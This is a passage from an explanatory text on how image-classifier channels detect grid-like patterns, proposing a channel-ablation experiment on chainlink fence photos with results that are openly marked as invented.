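Averages over classes can also be misleading about grid-like features. Burgert and colleagues examined all 1000 ImageNet classes and found that classification relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 per cent of them. But the classes for which it relied unusually little on local shape included corn, spider's web, zebra and stone wall, most of which have a repeating pattern. This suggests that classes with regular structure may behave differently from the rest, though it doesn't show which channels are responsible.

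Combining both kinds of test would connect the pattern to the channels. The experimenter could warp photographs of fences just enough to make the wire spacing uneven within 24 pixels, then classify them with and without the grid group. The invented results below continue the earlier example.

| Accuracy on chainlink fence (invented) | Original photographs | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 80% | 50% |
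| Grid group removed | 42% | 40% |

Uneven spacing lowers the full network's accuracy by 30 points, but by only 2 points once the grid channels are removed, which would suggest that these channels provide most of the benefit of regular spacing. The experimenter would have to confirm this with margins, because a network that recognises only 42 per cent of fences has fewer correct answers to lose. The experimenter would need to remove random groups of channels here too, because if that also made the network insensitive to spacing, the effect would not be specific to grid channels.
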